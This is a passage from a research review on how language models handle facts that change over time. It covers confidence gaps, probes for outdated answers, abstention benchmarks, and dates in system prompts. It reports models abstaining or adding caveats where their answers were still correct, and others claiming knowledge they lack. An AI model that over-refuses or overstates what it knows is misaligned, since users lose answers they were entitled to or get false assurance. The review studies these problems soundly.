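### A repetition with newer models

In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), Dey, Ounis and colleagues repeated the MULAN test on four of the original models and added three tuned Gemma 3 models. The gaps are again calculated from published averages.

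| Model | One permanent answer | Changeable | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 18 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.76 | 0.62 | 14 | 0.66 |
| Falcon | 0.34 | 0.17 | 17 | 0.92 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.26 | 20 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 1B, tuned | 0.67 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 0.87 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.69 |

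Dey and colleagues confirmed that models are less confident about changeable facts, but the effect of tuning on Llama-2 looks much smaller. The gap in confidence between permanent and changeable facts fell from 18 points to 14, compared with 27 to 9 in the first study. Confidence on permanent facts rose from 0.36 to 0.76. A uniform bonus of that size would have raised confidence on changeable facts to about 0.55, but it reached 0.62. In the first study, too, confidence on changeable facts rose more than a uniform bonus would predict.

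Llama-2-Chat has almost the same log-odds gap in both studies, so their results differ mainly for the base model, whose confidence was about a third lower in the repetition for both kinds of fact. Such a large difference between two runs of nominally the same test suggests that details of the set-up strongly affect a base model's first-token probability.

The Gemma models' confidence on changeable facts was also far above their scores. The 12-billion-parameter version had a confidence of 0.77 and a score of about 26 on these facts, compared with 0.87 and 51 on permanent facts. The Gemma models' log-odds gaps resemble Llama-2-Chat's, but Dey and colleagues did not test the base versions, so tuning may have had nothing to do with the resemblance.

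### What else could produce the gap

Fierro and colleagues gave the base models only the unfinished sentence, but gave the tuned models an instruction as well, in the format used for their tuning. A base model may continue "The head coach of the club is" with "Varga", "a former midfielder" or "the Swede". These continuations split the first-token probability even if they all refer to the same coach. An instruction can remove some of them and so raise the measured confidence without making the model more confident about who the coach is.

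The format could also narrow the gap. If a tuned model opens with a stock word, the first-token probability measures its confidence in that word, which could be equally high for coaches and birthplaces. The chat template explained only a small part of the overconfidence in the multiple-choice tests of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but such effects could be larger with open answers. Running the tuned models on the bare sentences and measuring the probability of the whole name would show how much the format affects the gap.

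Another difficulty is that permanent and changeable facts differ in other ways. Questions about continents have only a handful of possible answers, and Llama-2 scored 93 on them, against 23 on questions about head coaches. The subjects of the permanent facts were also better known, with pages on 87 Wikipedia sites on average, compared with 65 for the changeable ones. Fierro and colleagues checked whether fame influenced the results of other experiments, but not the comparison of confidence.

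A more suitable control is the group of facts with several answers at once, such as the countries that border Chile. These give the model several names to choose from, as a team's successive coaches do. Llama-2's gap between this group and the changeable facts fell from 0.58 to 0.26 in log-odds after tuning, and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the repetition. Because the gap fell by more than half in both studies, the narrowing in Llama-2 is less likely to come only from the number of possible answers. The same gap grew slightly in the pairs without RLHF.

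However, some facts in this control group can change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) points out that MULAN classes twin towns as permanent, although towns can end these partnerships or form new ones.

Dey and colleagues made a fairer comparison with DynamicQA, a test that draws its stable and changeable facts from the same kinds of question. The models were slightly more confident about the changeable facts, averaging 0.23 against 0.21 for the stable ones in Llama-2 and 0.61 against 0.60 in Llama-2-Chat. The gap in MULAN could therefore reflect the difference between questions about coaches and questions about birthplaces, rather than any sensitivity to whether a fact can change.

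But DynamicQA's labels are poor. It classes a fact as changeable if people have edited it repeatedly on Wikipedia, and 1,369 of its 2,495 changeable facts had only two edits, one more than the stable facts. Many of these edits may have corrected a mistake or replaced a name with a synonym. Some of the questions are about who directed a film, which hardly ever changes. So the result casts some doubt on MULAN's explanation but isn't a good test of it.

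Both studies also leave open how confident the models are in answers that have gone out of date. MULAN accepts past answers as correct. For Rafael Nadal's coach, it accepts Toni Nadal, Carlos Moyá or Francisco Roig, so the confidence of a model that named a former coach would be averaged with that of a model that named the current one. Scoring only against the current answer could lower the models' scores but not raise them, so their overconfidence would look at least as large.

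The evidence on preference training comes from only one pair of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat. Llama-2-Chat also went through instruction tuning, so RLHF alone may not explain the change. Results from Alpaca and Falcon-Instruct suggest that instruction tuning does not always narrow the gap, but those models were trained on different data and started from different base models.

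### Newer tuned models on users' questions

Most recent comparisons of base and tuned models don't test facts that change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that tuning raised confidence across three model families without a matching gain in accuracy, but it used reasoning benchmarks. Pletenev and colleagues tested more recent models on changeable facts, but did not test the base versions.

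In one study, researchers collected questions that people had asked an AI chat assistant, and trained linguists labelled each one as stable or changeable. The researchers then measured the uncertainty of 11 tuned models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, on 400 of these questions, half of each kind. They used two measures, one based on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and the other on how widely the model spread probability across possible tokens at each step. Every model was more uncertain on changeable questions, but the correlations between uncertainty and changeability were weak, ranging from 0.17 to 0.35.

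With equal numbers of changeable and stable questions, a correlation of 0.3 means that a randomly chosen changeable question has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen stable one about two times in three. A developer who used uncertainty to decide which answers get warnings would miss many that might be out of date and flag many that could not be.

Pletenev and colleagues' results hardly support a general trend with model size, although they see slightly stronger correlations in larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had correlations of about 0.20, while the 8-billion-parameter version had 0.33. In the Qwen family, the middle-sized model had the strongest correlation.

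The same models did much better when asked directly whether the answer to a question changes over time. With ten examples in the prompt, the larger Llama model averaged 0.875 across seven languages, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.637. This was the best average of the 12 models tested this way, yet the model's uncertainty was among the least related to whether facts change. So a model can recognise that the answer to a question about a coach changes over time and still give that answer almost as confidently as it names a capital.

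An assistant's decision to search can also correlate more strongly with whether a question's answer changes over time than with token confidence. When Pletenev and colleagues put their 400 questions to GPT-4o through its web interface, its searches had a correlation of at least 0.66 with whether the answer was changeable, and no more than 0.36 with any uncertainty measure they compared. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o decides when to search, so this behaviour could come from training or from a separate rule.

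## Whether models carry an internal signal that a fact is out of date

Tuned models can often identify questions whose answers change over time when asked directly. They may therefore contain information that should lower their confidence but does not affect their answers. Researchers look for this information with linear probes.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists, $\mathbf{h}$, and computes

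$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that a fact is changeable. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples without changing the language model. If the probe classifies new examples well, the activations contain information about the label. However, the model may not use that information, and the probe may rely on something that accompanies the label, such as the wording of the questions.

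### Changeable and permanent facts

Fierro and colleagues, who measured models' confidence with the MULAN test, also trained probes on the same base and tuned models. They gave each model a complete sentence, including the answer, and used the last layer's activations for the last token as the probe's input. They tested the probes on kinds of fact absent from the probes' training data.

When the probes had to separate changeable facts from facts with one permanent answer, their accuracy was mostly between 0.85 and 0.89, with little difference between base and tuned models. A classifier that saw only the words of the sentence templates reached 0.64. It reached 0.60 on a harder contrast, between changeable facts and permanent facts with several answers, such as a country's neighbours. The probes did better there too:

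| Models | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Compression, base | Compression, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.78 | 0.88 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat | 0.87 | 0.74 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Falcon and Falcon-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.87 | 9.5 | 12.7 |

Compression measures how much a probe shortens the message needed to transmit the labels. A value of 1 means the message is no shorter, and a high value means the probe learned the labels from few examples. When Fierro and colleagues labelled each kind of fact at random, compression on this contrast was between 1.4 and 7.5.

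Llama-2-Chat is the only one of these models trained with RLHF and the only tuned model whose probe is less accurate than its base version's. But its compression rose, so it is unclear from this pair whether RLHF weakens the signal.

Fierro and colleagues also told models to imagine a new answer to a question. Most models adopted the new answer more readily for changeable facts, which could mean they store such facts differently. However, Dey and colleagues found this pattern in only one of three Gemma 3 models.

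MULAN's probes detect the kind of fact, but not whether a particular fact has changed. They would classify the fact about Varga and the fact about the neighbouring club's coach the same way, even though only one of the two coaches has left.

### Outdated answers in six tuned models

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a fact had changed since a model's cutoff. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. Wikidata, an open database, supplied the dates when each holder took over and left. The study used six tuned models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

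The researchers sorted the answers by comparing them with these timelines. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the counts were:

| Group | New holder since the cutoff? | Model's answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable correct | No | The right holder | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who left before the cutoff | 130 |
| Other wrong answers | No | Any other wrong name | 1,611 |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | 190 |
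| Obsolete current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | 165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the timeline | 864 |

Another 272 answers fell outside these groups.

The answer "Varga" belongs in the "obsolete current" group, since Varga had the job at the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues' main figures for outdated answers concern stale recall, which is more like naming Varga's predecessor. For example, Llama-2-Chat named Thomas Tuchel as Paris Saint-Germain's coach in 2026. Tuchel had left before the model's cutoff in September 2022, so its training text could have shown that this answer was already wrong.

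In this data set, a new holder can be missing from the model's training data only if the question is about a year after the cutoff or the change came late in the cutoff year. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the year in the question. To limit this, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probes only on questions about years after the cutoff, and used different facts for training and testing.

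| Model | Assumed cutoff | Probe AUROC, all years | Probe AUROC, later years | Token entropy AUROC, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sept 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Sept 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dec 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
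| Gemma-2-2B-IT | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Other methods that were not trained on labels of changed facts, including measures of agreement among repeated answers and probes for correctness or uncertainty, also did little better than chance. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.57.

A separate probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation, with an AUROC of at least 0.89 in every model. The models' internal states therefore differ between outdated and invented answers. Some of the difference may come from how well known the subject is, since training text names more former coaches of Paris Saint-Germain than of NK Lokomotiva, a Croatian club for which Llama-2-Chat confabulated an answer.

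### Why entropy misses changed facts

Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers to stable questions, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations. These differences are compatible with near-chance detection because the AUROC compares all questions whose answers have changed with all those whose answers have not, and the models got most of the unchanged ones wrong too. Llama-2-Chat answered only 14% of the unchanged questions correctly.

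The counts for Llama-2-Chat show how average entropy can be nearly the same for changed and unchanged facts, even if it differs between types of answer. If correct answers have an entropy of 1.12, answers naming someone who held the post at or before the cutoff have 1.99, and all other wrong answers have 2.93, then the average is 2.62 for unchanged facts and 2.66 for changed ones. This is only an illustration, because the counts include questions about years before the cutoff. Entropy should distinguish changed from unchanged facts better in a model that knew most of the unchanged answers.

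Entropy gives some warning of stale recall. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale-recall answers on average across the six models, ranging from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5, which gave only 18 such answers. On average, 31% of stale-recall answers were more confident than the median correct answer, compared with about 50% if entropy carried no information. These figures exclude answers like "Varga", which could have lower entropy because they match the latest training text.

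Elbadry and colleagues argue that confidence-based methods inherently cannot detect changed facts, because the probe for change uses a direction in the model's activations that is nearly perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. Removing ten uncertainty directions changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.007, which is good evidence that the probe does not depend on them. The angles are weaker evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular probes can also produce correlated scores, as those for correctness and uncertainty did, with correlations as strong as −0.40.

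The researchers also traced how much each layer contributes to the answer and found similar patterns for stale recall and confabulation, with correlations above 0.81. They argue that this explains why the two cannot be distinguished by confidence, but a correlation measures similarity in the shape of the patterns, not their size. They also left out correct answers, which might follow the same pattern.

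### Changes the model never saw

A model with a March cutoff has the same weights whether or not the club dismisses Varga in June, so a probe gives the same question the same score in both cases. The activations can reveal at most that a change looked likely in March, not that the dismissal happened.

A detector that uses only the probability of a change can still reach a high AUROC. In an invented example, half the questions concern posts that have a 50% chance of getting a new holder each year, and the other half concern posts with a 5% chance. The questions are spread evenly over the first four years after the cutoff. A detector that uses only these rates and the year in the question has an AUROC of 0.89, the same as the average of Elbadry and colleagues' probes. If the questions cover only the first two years, its AUROC falls to 0.84.

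The real probes show a similar decline. The AUROC is 0.95 for Llama-2-Chat, which has at most four later years of questions, and 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models with June 2024 cutoffs, which have at most two. Restricting the questions to later years therefore may not have removed all the information in the date. The pattern could also arise because a longer period gives the probe more examples of change to learn from. A classifier that sees only the year and the kind of post would be a useful baseline, but the comparison does not include one.

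Training text can also contain clues that a particular fact will soon be out of date. Llama-2-Chat named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the office. At the model's cutoff, Wolf was near the end of his second consecutive term, the most the state allows. The model could have learned that he would leave soon without learning who would win the election.

Some models also represent whether a year lies beyond their training data. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a direction in the activations for a year in the prompt that affects the tense of the next verb. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the model usually switched between past and future tense as expected. A probe for changed facts could use the same information.

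Elbadry and colleagues tried to rule out explanations based on the question alone by giving the same questions to pairs of models with different training cutoffs. The facts had changed between the two cutoffs, so only the later model could have seen the change in training. In all twelve pairs, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time.

However, each model had its own probe, fitted to labels based on that model's cutoff. A probe that had learned only how far a year is past the cutoff could produce much the same result. The experiment shows that the score depends on the model as well as the question, but not that a model can detect a change missing from its training data. A stricter test would use one model and compare facts that seemed equally likely to change by the same year. The probe should then be unable to tell which ones did change.

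It could succeed if news of the changes had reached the training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that models frequently have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, so models may have seen some of the changes that Elbadry and colleagues count as unseen. The cutoff date they assume can also be too late. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, they use September 2023, the month of its release, but training data normally ends before a model's release.

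### Competition between possible answers

Activations may also reflect competition between several names. If someone new took over a post before the training cutoff, the training text supports both the old answer and the new one. *When Facts Change* (2025) reports that in 32% to 45% of cases, models gave an outdated answer to an open question but chose the current one from a list of options. Some of these choices could be guesses, but the result suggests that models have often learned both answers and give the older one.

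Elbadry and colleagues adopted this explanation after an experiment with steering, which means changing a model's activations while it answers. They used questions about heads of government to calculate the average difference between the activations for stale recall and those for correct answers. They then removed this difference from the activations or added a large amount of it.

Removing this direction changed none of Llama-2-Chat's 300 answers and 4% to 9% of the answers from three other models. These models therefore make little use of it when choosing an answer. Adding the direction lowered the stale answer's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) by 1.7 to 6.5 in the five models tested. The current holder's logit rose by less than 1 in four of the models and by 4.0 in Gemma-2-9B.

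The same addition also lowered the logit of correct answers and raised those of former holders in three of the five models. A direction that only marked answers as outdated should not lower the logits of correct ones. The results fit competition between answers better, since the addition lowers the leading answer's logit and often raises those of its rivals. But the vector added was as large as a typical activation, and the researchers did not report the effect of adding a random vector of the same size. They also steered along a difference of averages rather than the direction their probe uses, so the experiment does not establish what the probe detects.

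Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in another paper called *When Facts Change*, report that smaller models rarely detect a conflict between older and newer knowledge, while larger models detect it but fail to act on their own judgement that the fact can change.

### A test with copies from each training stage

Elbadry and colleagues did not include base models in their comparison, so their results cannot show whether feedback training hides a signal that base models would act on. Other research suggests that some internal information survives tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for truthfulness is very similar in base and tuned models, while the direction for refusal differs. Entropy neurons, which regulate how widely a model spreads its probabilities, did not explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models. Van Adrichem and colleagues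 followed OLMo 2 through its training stages and found that the year implied by its verb tenses hardly changed during tuning.

Saved copies like those of OLMo 2 would allow a direct test. Researchers could ask about governors near the end of their last permitted term and governors who had just won their first, naming the same later year for both groups. The groups differ in how likely a change of governor was, judged from the training cutoff, and the model could have learned this from its training text. Researchers should give every copy the same questions and answers, with and without the chat template, so that differences in the copies' own answers do not affect the activations.

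The researchers would fit a new probe to each copy and also apply the base model's probe to the later copies. At every stage they would compare the two groups of governors on token confidence and on how often the model adds a caveat. If preference training hides the signal, new probes should work as well after training as before, but the differences in confidence and caveats should shrink. If training erases the signal, the new probes should get worse too. If only the base model's probe fails, the tuned model still has the information but represents it differently.

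## What assistants say about the limits of their knowledge

A model can have information that a fact has probably changed and still not warn the user. Assistants also make the opposite mistake, warning users or declining to answer when the answer they learned is still right. The developer's instructions and web search results also affect what an assistant says about its limits, so training is not the only cause of either mistake.

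### GPT-4's abstentions

In May 2023, Zhang and Choi put the 322 questions from their calibration test to GPT-4. It abstained on 86% of them: 95% of those whose answer had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of those whose answer had not. These percentages correspond to roughly the following numbers of questions:

| | Answer had changed | Answer had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 abstained | 149 | 130 |
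| GPT-4 gave a definite answer | 8 | 35 |

Users could infer very little from an abstention about whether the answer had changed. The answer had changed for 49% of all test questions and for 53% of those on which GPT-4 abstained. A definite answer was more informative, since only 19% of the questions that received one had a changed answer, but GPT-4 gave definite answers to fewer than one question in seven. When used to detect changed answers, its abstentions had an AUROC of 0.58.

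GPT-4's odds of abstaining were 19 to 1 for changed answers and just under 4 to 1 for unchanged ones, a gap of about 1.6 in log-odds. The difference was hard to see because GPT-4 abstained so often in both groups. A uniform reward for caveats would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. The gap is also uncertain because it depends on only about eight definite answers in the changed group.

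Zhang and Choi conclude that GPT-4 overestimates how often it has to abstain. Their test only partly supports this, because GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021, so it could have learned both the old and the new answers. Some of the "unchanged" answers may also have changed in the 20 months between the cutoff and the test. If about half of such facts change in three years, at a steady rate, then about 31% would change in 20 months, and a model that knew every answer at its cutoff would be right 69% of the time.

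By the formula from Kalai and colleagues, a model with a 69% chance of getting a typical question of this kind right should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, but abstain if the penalty is three times the reward.

The scoring counted a reply as an abstention if it mentioned the cutoff or real-time information, even if it also gave an answer. Zhang and Choi print two such replies from ChatGPT. When asked who the US president was, it named Joe Biden as president at its last update, warned that this might have changed and recommended checking official websites. Biden was still president, so the caveat was unnecessary. When asked about the last NBA champions, it named the Milwaukee Bucks as of its last update. Another team had won since, but the statement was still true because it was limited to the last update. Neither reply included an estimate of how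 likely the answer was to have changed, which the researchers' discount for age provides.

GPT-4's caution may also have come partly from its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Zhang and Choi used one that OpenAI's documentation recommended. With every question, it gave GPT-4 both the cutoff and the current date, May 12, 2023, which was 20 months later. They report no comparison without those dates, so the 86% reflects the combined effect of training and prompt.

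### "Stale" questions in AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. The reasons include false premises, missing information and answers that nobody knows. The "stale" category covers events that occurred after a model's training, so answers in its training data may be out of date.

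This category mixes outdated facts with new events, so a model could score well by declining to answer questions about new events while still stating outdated facts without hedging, such as that the coach is Varga.

The main score is recall, which measures how often the model abstains when it should. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a recall of 95% on stale questions, 79% on questions with no known answer and 53% on questions with a false premise. On a smaller sample of the benchmark, its recall on stale questions was 74%, so the result depends heavily on which questions the test includes.

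A second score, precision, is the share of the model's abstentions that are correct according to the benchmark's labels. For stale questions, those labels make the score hard to interpret. Some of the questions come from FreshQA, a regularly updated set about current affairs. Kirichenko and colleagues compared its versions of October 28 and December 18, 2024, and labeled abstention as correct only where the answer had changed between them.

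The benchmark used the same two dates for every model, including those with much earlier cutoffs. Llama 3.1's reported cutoff is December 2023. If a club replaced its coach in June 2024, both versions of FreshQA would list the new coach, so the benchmark would call for a definite answer. If Llama 3.1 gave the old coach's name with a warning about its cutoff, the benchmark would count the warning as unnecessary, even though the name was out of date.

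Another model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, classified which replies were abstentions. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Its prompt included the benchmark's label for each question, with a warning that the label could be wrong. This may have biased it towards the label and made the tested models look better at choosing when to abstain.

### Tülu 3 after each training stage

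Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the versions of Tülu 3 that Lambert and colleagues released after each stage of training. The averages below cover the whole benchmark, not just stale questions. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on questions the model should answer.

| Copy | 8B: accuracy | 8B: recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
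| After instruction tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After training on checked answers | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Instruction tuning lowered recall by one point in the smaller model and raised it by eight points in the larger one. DPO raised it by ten points in both. Training on checked answers then lowered it by one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear right-or-wrong reward may make models worse at handling unanswerable questions, but on average the harm is small.

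The effect of DPO is surprising if raters and reward models generally dislike hedging. One explanation is that the training data included examples from CoCoNot, a set of prompts that an assistant should not simply comply with. The benchmark tests the models on other prompts from the same set. Tülu 3 may therefore have learned to abstain on that kind of prompt without becoming more cautious elsewhere.

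Another possible explanation is that abstention is defined broadly. If a user asks how fast leopards with wings fly, the reply "Leopards don't have wings" counts as abstaining, although it expresses no doubt. DPO could therefore raise recall by making replies more helpful, while making the model sound surer about facts such as a team's coach or a country's capital.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that instruction tuning and DPO tended to improve recall on stale questions, as they did in most categories, but precision fell. They believe the tuned models abstained too often. Part of this apparent excess could be sensible caution, since the labels treat some outdated answers as current. Still, the finding shows that tuning can add caveats about time as well as remove them.

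Reasoning models abstained much less than the models they came from. Average recall was 43% for s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B, and 71% for the original. Recall was 46% for a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for the original. The reasoning models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer may miss a warning. The reasoning version of Llama learned from another model's outputs, so its comparison with the original does not isolate the effect of rewarding checked answers.

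### Refusals about new events

In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to questions about events in different years. They collected notable events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and the world, from 2015 to April 2025, and had a model write questions from the news reports cited in the summaries. This produced about 23,000 questions, including translations.

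They report refusal rates for four periods: 2015–2017, 2018–2020, 2021–2022 and 2023–2025. The accuracy of the nine tested models stayed fairly stable across the first three periods. In the last, accuracy dropped and most models refused much more often. That period includes events from before and after the models' cutoffs, which ranged from 2023 to August 2024, so the grouping cannot show whether refusals began to rise at the cutoff or months before it.

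The question prompt in TiEBe contained no current date or knowledge cutoff. The rise in refusals is therefore better evidence that tuned models have learned something about where their knowledge ends than GPT-4's abstentions are. They could have learned it from the tuning data or because nothing in memory matched the question.

Refusals did not always match the limits of a model's knowledge. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, often refused questions about events well before its cutoff. Qwen 2 72B refused more often when the same questions were in languages other than English. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the model may need more confidence before answering in those languages.

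These results provide little evidence about outdated facts. The instructions for writing questions called for the past tense and excluded information that keeps changing, such as the present status of a situation. They would allow a question about who won an election in 2024 but not one about who holds the office now.

### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

An assistant can say it knows a fact when it doesn't, or say it doesn't know one when it does. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found both errors in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are month-end share prices, monthly figures such as inflation, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For each fact, a model first had to pick the right value from a short list. In a separate question, it had to pick a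 value along with a statement that it either knew the value or did not know it and was guessing.

Some values are easy to guess because they barely change from month to month. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy only on interest-rate decisions and on numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. This left 1,340 facts. They gave interest-rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight, and chance accuracy across all the facts was about 27%.

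The next table shows accuracy on those facts and the share of all 2,226 facts that each model claimed to know. The last two columns show when each measure fell below a threshold based on the model's results for 2015–2020.

| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing | Accuracy ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
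| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

The percentage of facts GPT-5 said it knew was only half the percentage it answered correctly. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the right value, $55.51. Its claims were still informative, since it was right 95% of the time when it said it knew a fact and 61% when it didn't. Its claims and its accuracy also dropped off in the same quarter, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff.

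GPT-5 may have a strict standard for the word "know". If it claims to know a fact only when it is at least 90% sure, it could deny knowing many facts that it would usually get right, without being badly calibrated. The standard also seems to vary with the subject. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know the price only 5% of the time, whereas all four models claimed to know interest-rate decisions about as often as they got them right. Remembering roughly what a share cost may be enough to choose the price from a list but not enough to claim to know it exactly.

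Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims continued until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. To find the end of accuracy, Qian and colleagues used the threshold

$$T = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C)$$

where $B$ is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and $C$ is chance. A model that was right 67% of the time in those years would have a threshold of 47%. They took the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above it. Claims ended when their rate fell below half its 2015–2020 level. With a less demanding threshold, Llama's gap was still six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so the exact size of a gap is uncertain.

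Llama was more cautious about later facts, denying knowledge of 22% of the controlled facts dated up to the end of its measured knowledge and 78% of those dated afterwards. Its remaining claims to know later facts may reflect the cutoff it had learned, which it gave as December 2023 when asked, matching the date its developer states. A model can learn that date during tuning without learning how little it remembers about the preceding two years.

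The benchmark tests how well finished models recognise what they know. This matters for "Varga" because a model that overstates its knowledge of recent years is unlikely to warn that it missed a change. The benchmark does not compare models before and after tuning or test outdated facts, because a fact tied to a date, such as inflation in June 2023, stays true.

### Costs to the user

Suppose a developer builds an assistant that searches the web only when the model denies knowing an answer. Up to the end of its measured knowledge, GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts but answered 75% of those correctly. With GPT-5, the assistant would therefore search unnecessarily for about a third of all the facts, which takes time, costs money and can introduce errors from the search results.

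With Llama, the assistant would not search for the 22% of later facts that the model still claimed to know, even though its accuracy on that period was at chance. These mistakes are fewer, but the user gets a wrong answer and an assurance that the model knows it. In Zhou and colleagues' guessing game, false confidence did more lasting damage to people's decisions than unnecessary doubt.

If an assistant adds a warning to nearly every answer about the present, users may stop reading the warnings and fail to check answers that are outdated.

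### Dates in the system prompt

OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-4 gave two dates but no instructions for handling the gap between them. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a much fuller prompt. They gave the model a cutoff of December 2023, told it to answer as a well-informed person would have that month, and allowed it to mention this where relevant. They also told it to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient.

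This prompt raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. The models' weights were the same with and without it, so training cannot explain the difference. But the prompt also contained instructions about false premises and unclear requests, so the result does not show that the date alone caused the improvement.

Language models can treat the end of their training as the present. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The meeting took place in November 2023, and the model's stated cutoff is October 2023. GPT-4o replied that "as of now" there was no public record of a meeting. This would have been true at the cutoff but was false by the time the model was released. Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same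 tendency.

The researchers then added a system prompt stating that the model's cutoff was November 2023. GPT-4o gave the correct date, November 15. Its training data may have contained some text from after the stated cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues cannot rule out that it guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Either way, the model's first answer had stated a limit of its knowledge as if it were a fact about the world.

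Qian and colleagues tested on a larger scale how giving models a date affects their answers. They asked them to predict each value, then asked again, telling them to assume it was the end of the previous month and to answer as they would have then.

| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, past date | Right, no date | Right, past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
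| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |

The instruction almost eliminated claims of knowledge in three of the four models and barely changed accuracy in any of them. An assistant that says it does not know something may therefore be following an instruction to adopt a particular point of view. The test moved the date back, but a developer who tells an assistant that it is September moves the date forward from the cutoff, and this could lead the assistant to add more caveats about the coach.

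A system prompt can also supply new facts. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A user who asked about the presidency would get a current and confident answer, but that answer would not show that the model itself was well calibrated about changes of office.

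Paleka and colleagues also note that preference data collected after a model's stated cutoff can add a little newer information. Feedback training can therefore slightly update what a model knows, as well as change how it talks about its cutoff.

### Outdated pages in search results

An assistant that searches the web may find Lindqvist's name, but it may also find an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested what happens when a model that knows the current answer receives a document with an outdated one. Its benchmark has 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform policies in which official sources show that a once-correct answer no longer applies. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

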